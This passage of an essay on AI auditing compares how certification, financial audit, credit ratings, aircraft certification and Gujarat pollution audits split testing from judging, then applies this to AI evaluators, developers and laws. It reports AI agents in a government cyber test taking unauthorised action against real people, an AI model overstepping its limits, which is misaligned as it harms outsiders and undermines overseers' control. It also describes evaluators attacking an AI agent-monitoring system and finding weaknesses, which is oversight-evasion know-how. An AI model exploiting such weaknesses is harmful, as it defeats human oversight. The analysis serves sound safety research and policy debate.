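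NIST responded partly by checking less. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* describes a 2024 plan to offer vendors interim validations, which Lawlor said did not significantly shorten the wait. NIST then told laboratories that it would do focused reviews of some modules. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, describes work to automate the process, which could speed it up without making the checks less thorough.

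On 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries. Only 13 of the 173 modules it named were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had been waiting for less than a month. About 50 were back with the laboratories for answers to reviewers' comments. Those comments suggest that the reviewers do more than approve whatever the laboratories send, though the list does not show how many concern security rather than paperwork.

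ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification can cost a vendor more than $200,000 in government fees, laboratory work and consultancy. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but a year's delay would be a bigger problem.

### Assessors who also certify

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how well US defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. At its second level, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements. The same private firm assesses the contractor and issues the certificate. Under the EU's AI Act, private "notified bodies" similarly both assess and certify some high-risk systems.

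The federal rule, in the eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, requires at least two certified assessors on each team. A certified assessor outside the team must check that the data are accurate and complete before the firm submits them. This separation is weaker than the one ISO/IEC 17065 requires, because the rule does not require this person to make the decision. The rule holds the firms to a different ISO standard, written for inspection bodies.

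The appeals process is stronger. A contractor first appeals to the assessment firm. *CMMC accreditation body proposes changes to appeals process, conflicts-of-interest policy* (Friedman, 2024) describes a draft rule under which a person or panel with no connection to the assessment would consider the appeal. A contractor or firm that is unhappy with the result can take the case to the Cyber AB, the non-profit organisation that accredits the firms.

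The Cyber AB's *Appeals Process* (2024) gives appellants 21 days to appeal after they receive the decision. A board of at least three people with no earlier involvement investigates the case, holds a video hearing unless the appellant waives it, and makes a final decision by majority vote. Unlike the chamber that reviewed the Outreau detentions, the board can investigate the case itself, so it does not have to rely on the assessor's file. But the original decision remains in force during the appeal, so a contractor wrongly refused a certificate could lose a contract before the board overturns the refusal.

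The Cyber AB is outside the assessment firm but has some interest in the result, since a ruling against a firm may reflect badly on the body that accredited it. When somebody appeals against one of the Cyber AB's own accreditation decisions, its employees and directors cannot sit on the board that hears the appeal, but the procedure does not apply that ban to contractors' appeals. The accreditation system had other weaknesses, and in January 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) faulted the defence department's oversight of how assessment firms gained authorisation.

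Government assessors assess contractors at the highest CMMC level, and appeals go back to the same government assessment centre, according to the eCFR. A contractor can therefore get a more independent appeal against a private firm's assessment than against the government's. The department can also ask the centre to reassess a contractor, which gives it a way to correct a false pass.

In July 2026 the department suspended the next phase of the programme, which would have made private certification a condition of many more contracts from November. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), issued under the department's new name, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy. The department kept self-assessments and some government assessments. MeriTalk reported that it also complained of severe shortages of assessors. One assessment firm told ExecutiveGov in May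 that its next opening was around November, though it denied that long waits were common.

More than half of the respondents to the department's consultation supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The Cyber AB (2026) replied that about 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates and that self-assessment had failed before. It said this was partly because security staff who report problems may appear to have done their own jobs badly. The Cyber AB has an obvious stake in private certification, but its explanation is plausible, and it admitted that its own self-assessment had been less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

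CMMC drew complaints about cost and capacity even though no government office had to approve each certificate. Much of the cost came from meeting and documenting the security requirements, which contractors would have to do whoever made the final decision. Letting the same AI auditor test a model and decide whether it is safe would therefore not guarantee quick or cheap audits.

### Second partners and rating committees

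In a financial audit, the same firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. For companies listed in the United States, a second partner or someone of similar standing must review the audit before the firm can release its report. The reviewer cannot make decisions for the audit team, and anyone who has led the audit must normally wait two years before reviewing it. The reviewer can block the report, but usually works from the team's papers and conversations with its members, without gathering new evidence.

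A company cannot formally appeal its auditor's opinion. It can argue with the auditor before the report comes out, or hire a different firm the next year. In the United States, a listed company that changes auditor must publicly disclose the change and any recent serious disagreements, which makes switching less attractive. An AI developer that could quietly replace a strict auditor would face less pressure to accept a bad result.

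The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects a selection of finished audits. In about 46% of those it inspected in 2023, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. A second reviewer inside the firm was supposed to examine the most important judgments in each of these audits before the firm released its report. The figure probably exaggerates the overall problem, since inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a second reviewer inside the same firm catches most weak work.

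Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. An analyst studies the borrower and recommends a rating, and a committee votes on it. The other committee members can object to the recommendation, but the analyst usually votes too, which ISO/IEC 17065 would not allow because the analyst gathered the evidence.

Before publishing a rating, a credit rating agency normally lets the borrower check the announcement for factual errors and confidential information. EU rules require at least a full working day's notice. The borrower can also ask the agency to reconsider, usually by supplying new information. The agency decides whether to reopen the case, and one of its own committees hears it. An AI auditor could easily adopt the factual check, but a day would be far too short to rerun a disputed test.

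In 2007, staff at the credit rating agency Moody's discovered that a coding error had inflated the model results behind its ratings of some complex European debt products by 1.5 to 3.5 notches on its scale. The SEC reported in 2010 that a rating committee had voted against correcting the ratings, partly because it worried about damage to Moody's reputation. The committee understood the technical problem and had the power to fix it, but like any body that hears internal appeals, it belonged to the organisation that would have had to admit the mistake.

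### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new type of airliner. American law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to a manufacturer's employees, who then act on the FAA's behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employees examined much of the evidence that the aircraft met safety rules, and the FAA issued the certificate in March 2017. Boeing therefore paid and promoted many of the people investigating its own aircraft, even though investigation and certification were structurally separate on paper.

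The most serious flaw involved MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the extension. False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

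A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to represent the agency's interests. In 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, after colleagues warned that calling it new could lead to more certification work and pilot training. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

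An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an effective part of aircraft certification and should continue. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else, and the FAA would need many more specialists to do all the work itself. AI regulators would face the same difficulty, because the people who best understand a new model usually work for its developer. The strongest objection to what happened at Boeing is that the FAA depended on the company's staff both to do the work and to tell it which parts needed a closer look.

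In December 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturer's employees who do certification work on its behalf and strengthened the ban on managers interfering with them, but it left them employed by the manufacturer.

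### What recurs, and what survival proves

The table compares the systems other than aircraft certification, where the formal roles say little about who was independent.

| System | Who tests | Who decides | Who hears a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifier or outside laboratory | Someone else at the certifier | An uninvolved person at the certifier |
| Common Criteria | Licensed laboratory | Separate certification body | The certification body, under its own procedure |
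| Cryptographic validation | Private laboratory | NIST and the Canadian centre | Government reviewers, during the exchange of comments |
| CMMC, second level | Assessment firm | The same firm | The firm, then the Cyber AB |
| Financial audit | Audit firm | The same firm, with a second reviewer's approval | Nobody, once the firm has issued its opinion |
| Credit rating | Analyst | Committee at the same agency | A committee at the same agency |

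In almost all of these systems, a second person reviews the evidence before a verdict, usually without repeating the tests. This protects against an investigator who draws the wrong conclusion from good evidence, but it does less about evidence the investigator never collected. The second person is more useful if they can send the work back with questions, as NIST's reviewers do.

The routes in the last column mostly serve the company that wants the certificate or rating. False passes come to light in other ways, such as the audit regulator's inspections, the defence department's power to order a new assessment, or outside researchers like those who found the Infineon flaw. Regulators certified the 737 MAX and grounded it only after two crashes.

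The long survival of these systems does not prove that they work. A certifier can stay in business because the law or a large customer requires a certificate, even if the certificate is weak evidence of safety. Moody's downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, and it is still one of the world's largest rating agencies. A low number of known failures does not prove that certification works either, because many products would have been safe without it and some flaws stay hidden for years.

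Researchers could get better evidence by retesting a random sample of certified products without knowing the original results, then comparing the errors under different divisions of roles. NIST's change of practice offers a chance to do something similar. If NIST gave some modules a full review and others a lighter one, an independent laboratory could retest both groups and count the flaws each kind of review had missed. The comparison would be fair only if NIST had assigned the reviews at random or the modules were otherwise alike.

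## Who gathers the evidence and who gives the verdict on AI models now?

Developers still decide whether most AI models are safe enough to release. Outside evaluators test the models or criticise the developers' evidence, but private evaluators have no legal power to block a release. Some governments have that power. The European Commission can evaluate a model and require its developer to withdraw it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw two of them for 19 days. The powerful bodies that both investigate and judge models are therefore mainly inside AI companies and governments today.

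### What outside evaluators do

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, does several jobs that people call auditing. According to METR's list of its work, in 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and reviewed reports in which Anthropic assesses its own risks. It also tried to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside their companies. METR gathers new evidence when it tests models and monitoring systems, but in its reviews it mostly judges evidence the developer has already gathered. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, also tests models for developers.

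Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's trial assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which non-public evidence METR could publish, but could not edit the conclusions.

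The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body founded in 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time the report was published. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

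Some of AISI's research is about testing methods. Evaluators usually cap the computing power that an AI agent can use during a test, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. Evaluators therefore face in practice the kind of choice described in the earlier hacking example, between one attempt and 20. AISI has also released a tool that runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. This gives testers, who may be hoping for a particular answer, less control over when to stop.

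Developers have promised to use outside evaluators more. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. It later announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says it is giving METR this access because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information. The evaluators supply evidence and conclusions, but Anthropic still makes the decisions.

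### When the developer's evidence falls short

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

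METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

An adjudicator who could read only Anthropic's file might therefore have rejected a conclusion that was probably correct. METR avoided this because it also tests models, which is a reason not to strictly separate investigating from judging. But METR was relying on its own test results, and nobody in the review was responsible for challenging them. The lack of public reports was also fairly weak evidence, since a developer may notice a dangerous capability long before outsiders do.

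Anthropic prepared changes to its report in response, and METR published a second review of those changes. By then Opus 4.6 had been on the market for some time, so even a firm objection would have come too late to affect its release.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its most ambitious review, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI models help build their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before developers or governments are ready for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, for a combined time equal to about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

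METR had unusually good access, but mostly to Anthropic's records. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test those models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

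METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it did not account for METR's choices about how to analyse the data, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. An adjudicator with a fixed limit of, say, 1.5 could have reached either verdict from the same data.

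METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material was important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to keep other developers from using the details to speed up their work. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

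A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The MPs therefore had less to go on than the French investigating chamber, which had the magistrate's incomplete file, because they had only METR's conclusion and the part of the file that Anthropic was willing to publish.

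Giving the final judgment to a separate body would not have solved this problem unless that body could also see the confidential evidence. It could then have asked whether METR's choice of method was fair, instead of having to trust METR as everybody else does.

Cotra (2026) argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In Cotra's view, it is too early to talk of "auditing" safety, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and developers' claims about it are usually too vague to prove or disprove. Outside investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses and publishing the results so that others can reach their own conclusions. Publishing would also help people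 tell good evaluators from those that are bad or too friendly to developers.

That is a good argument against certifying more than the science can support. But developers have to decide whether to train, use and release models before the science is settled. If outside bodies refuse to give verdicts until then, the only verdicts will be the developers' own.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

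Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, but thought a figure above two was plausible.

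METR read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate if the estimate was right, but it would have been just as accurate for a figure of 1.2. Only an outsider with access to the private report could have noticed how much the wording left out.

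METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It disagreed about the threshold, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed already.

METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The explanation did not settle whether METR had been right about the July models. Anthropic had written the threshold, gathered the data and made both the initial decision that it had not met the threshold and the later decision that it had.

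Later in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. White described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary. METR cannot order such a delay or stop Anthropic from ending it.

Evaluators also have little power to ensure that a developer fixes what they find. In an exercise reported in October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified the repairs.

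### A "Critical" rating, and a release

OpenAI has its own scale for dangerous capabilities, called the Preparedness Framework. Under this framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

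OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after saying that early tests could not rule out the Critical level and that it had stepped up work on its safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) describes it as the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold. The model had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting software flaws, and had found previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. "Critical" therefore describes what a model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

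On 1 December 2026 AISI published its own evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for the two newer models.

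The test is mainly relevant to the second part of OpenAI's definition, because the models had to work out their own route through a protected network. It is less relevant to whether they could find flaws in many real critical systems. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Someone who read "well-protected" strictly might not count it. Under OpenAI's framework, OpenAI itself is the adjudicator who settles such disagreements.

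AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could do with the models. This was a sensible way to measure capability, but the decision to release a model also depends on its safeguards. OpenAI had already released both models by the time AISI published. AISI agreed with OpenAI, which had given its own model the most serious rating. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold is a better test of outside review, because the evaluator in that case suspected that the developer's assessment was too favourable.

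AISI has also had to judge its own work. In July 2026, AI agents in a cyber test that AISI had designed and run took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later published an investigation into why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had behaved as it did and what the case meant for oversight. AISI was therefore partly investigating its own precautions.

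### Private auditors in state law

The 2025 drafts of California's SB 813 came much closer to creating the combined auditor that critics describe. They would have let one private body set the safety requirements, assess models against them, certify those that passed and withdraw certificates from those that later failed. Certified developers would have had an advantage in court.

The act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 keeps the private bodies but removes most of the legal force of their audits. Since a court must treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive, an injured person can argue that the auditor ran weak tests, and a developer that failed its audit can argue that the standard was unsuitable. A lawsuit could therefore act as a partial check on the audit, but only after someone has been harmed and gone to court.

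California's second law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors, which shows customers and officials who is doing audits but does not check whether a particular verdict is right. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring major developers to have an outside audit every year, with a report signed by a lead auditor. The signature makes one person answerable for the conclusion, but it may also tie investigating more closely to judging, because the person who signs an audit has normally directed the work behind it. A simple remedy would be for AI audit firms to require a second partner's approval, as audits of company accounts do.

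A duty to have an audit is weaker than a duty to pass one. An unfavourable report can still hurt a developer by driving away customers, insurers or investors, but auditors who depend on developers for money and access may hesitate to write such a report.

### Two withdrawn models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In the same month, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October article in *Lawfare* concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

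American law gives a company few ways to fight an export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the rule that keeps investigators out of the decision and the usual right to have a court review an agency's actions. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company that the government had placed on a trade blacklist made the second kind of claim. A federal appeals court set a very high standard for such claims, and the company lost. Commerce Department rules also allow some appeals to a senior official in the same department.

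A court case would have done little for Anthropic anyway, because few courts could have decided a technical dispute within 19 days. *The Information* reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell what standard the officials who test a model apply, or whether those officials also recommend what should happen to it.

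### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving such powers a clearer legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (*Transformer*, 2026) described three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that can block a model without such standards has wide discretion, and a developer would struggle to show that it had applied the wrong test. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That approval would probably fall under the exemption for initial licences, unless Congress wrote stricter rules into the bill.

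The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would learn far more than an official reading a report in Washington. But evaluators who spend months in a company may become attached to a theory about it or to the people they work with. The draft could let them investigate freely but leave the decision to officials who can question them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, by which time developers may have released several more generations of models.

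### The European Commission as tester and judge

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the clearest combination of gathering evidence and giving the verdict. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if these don't show whether the developer has followed the rules, evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

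The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and can require access to the model, including its source code. The experts may come from the same scientific panel that gave the warning, so a panel member who had already concluded that a model was dangerous could end up testing it. The bail research described earlier is a reason for the Commission to choose somebody else.

After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to follow the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept a developer's promises and make them binding. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for disobeying, refusing access or breaking the Act's rules. The Commission makes these decisions itself, even when outside experts have done the testing.

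The Act gives developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. For other measures, the Act borrows from EU product law, which gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases. The authority must also give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision.

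The EU courts can review a fine in full, as they do in competition cases, but they review an order to withdraw a model more narrowly, even though a large developer could survive a fine more easily. The developer can ask the General Court to annul the order, and the judges will check the facts, the reasoning and the law, but they cannot replace the order with one of their own. The order also stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, so an annulment after a case as long as Intel's would help the developer little.

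Appeals against the notified bodies that certify high-risk systems follow separate rules.

### Where one body does everything

The table compares who performs each step of an audit, and what the judge of the evidence can do with the answer.

| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Gathers the evidence | Judges it | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's published opinion | Anthropic can delay or release it |
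| OpenAI's Critical rating | OpenAI | OpenAI, with further tests by AISI | OpenAI, with AISI's published opinion | OpenAI can delay or release it |
| SB 813, as first drafted | Private body | Private body | Private body | The body could have certified or decertified it |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | EU legislators | The Commission or its experts | The Commission | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

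METR and AISI both investigate and judge AI models, but others make the decisions that follow. If the two bodies stopped judging, the public would lose an informed second opinion, and nobody would have less power over a model. The case for separating investigation from judgment is stronger for the Commission, whose verdicts bind developers, although the right to respond and the EU courts already provide some of the protection critics want. The case is stronger still for the US export controls, where one department can act quickly and courts can do little about it.

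Developers combine the roles of investigator and judge most completely, since they also write the standard and profit when a model passes. They hold both roles well before release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous while still inside the company, and its work at Anthropic relied on records of models that the public had never used. A law that requires approval only before release would leave the developer as the sole investigator and judge while a model is still internal.

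## Is the AI auditor too powerful or too dependent?

Private AI auditors currently depend on developers more than they have power over them. An examining magistrate can order a search, but an auditor has to ask the developer for evidence, and the developer may also have chosen the auditor and be paying its fee. Such an auditor is more likely to pass an unsafe model than to refuse a safe one, and separating investigation from judgment would do little to change that. Auditors gain power if developers need a certificate to release, insure or sell a model and only a few auditors can issue one.

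### What a magistrate can do that an auditor can't

A French examining magistrate can have the police search an office or tap a phone, and until 2001 could also jail a suspect. The suspect doesn't choose or pay the magistrate, and can't replace them with someone friendlier.

A private auditor works under a contract. If the developer withholds a document, the auditor can say so in its report or withdraw, but it can't force the developer to hand the document over. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, yet the company could still refuse requests and remove evidence from the published report. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, which may discourage them from reporting damaging findings. Evaluators that take no money from developers can face the same pressure.

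The comparison with a magistrate suits the European Commission better than private auditors, because the Commission can fine a developer that withholds documents or access. As a partial substitute for this power, Brundage and colleagues suggest that private auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can when a company withholds records. An independent mediator would quickly settle disputes about what the auditor may see. But an unfavourable conclusion only threatens a developer that needs this particular auditor's approval.

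### Shopping for an opinion

Opinion shopping means looking for an auditor that will give the answer the client wants. A developer might hire an auditor with a lenient record, or drop one that wrote a critical report. This can push auditors to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe, because they can see which competitors keep getting work.

Shopping for a favorable auditor can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model is close to the pass mark, and each of five auditors has a 30% chance of passing it. A developer that hires one at random has a 30% chance of a pass. If it can privately consult all five and publish only the best result, its chance rises to 83%. This assumes the auditors' errors are independent. Auditors who use similar tests would agree more often, so the real figure would be lower. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they start, including those they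 abandon, would expose this practice.

Developers may also be able to influence the test. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says the company always works with the client to define a good result because there are no clear standards. That makes sense for an unusual product, since the client knows how people will use it, but it also lets a client ask for an easy test.

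Concern for their reputation, however, gives auditors a reason to be rigorous. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud was exposed. But a bad audit damages an auditor's reputation only if people find out about it. An unsafe model may cause no visible harm for years, and most of the evidence behind the audit may stay confidential.

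### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' dependence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports.

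Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of the plants kept the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

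1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

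Towards the end, the researchers re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors had also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because it was cheaper to invent a figure just inside the limit than to measure a very low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

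The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of the particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

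Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. An honest audit changed a plant's behaviour if the pollution it reported was high enough to risk these penalties.

### What the experiment can tell AI auditors

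The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The changes probably depended on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could have paid its assigned auditor on the side. If plants had still chosen their auditors, even an auditor facing re-checks would have had a reason to seem lenient. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported under the new system jumped when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

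None of the four changes separated investigation from judgment. Under both systems, the same auditor measured the pollution and reported whether it was within the limit, and the regulator decided on any penalty. Under the old system, the regulator was therefore already separate from the auditor and could punish, but it was working from false readings. It knew the reports were unreliable and mostly gave them only a formal review. Separating an AI auditor's testing from its judging would fail in the same way if the developer still chose and paid the people who ran the tests.

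Re-checks would be harder to use for AI than for pollution in Gujarat, where the limits were exact numbers. Another laboratory could confirm that a model solved 31 of the 200 hacking tasks, but it would be harder to confirm the auditor's opinion that those 31 were harmless.

AI auditors also have fewer clients. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified one reading at each plant, and each reading had an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, it would escape detection about 4% of the time. At the same re-check rate, an AI auditor that falsified one result for each of three developers would escape detection about half the time. A regulator would need to re-check a larger share of AI audits to deter cheating as strongly.

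### Payment, clients and shares

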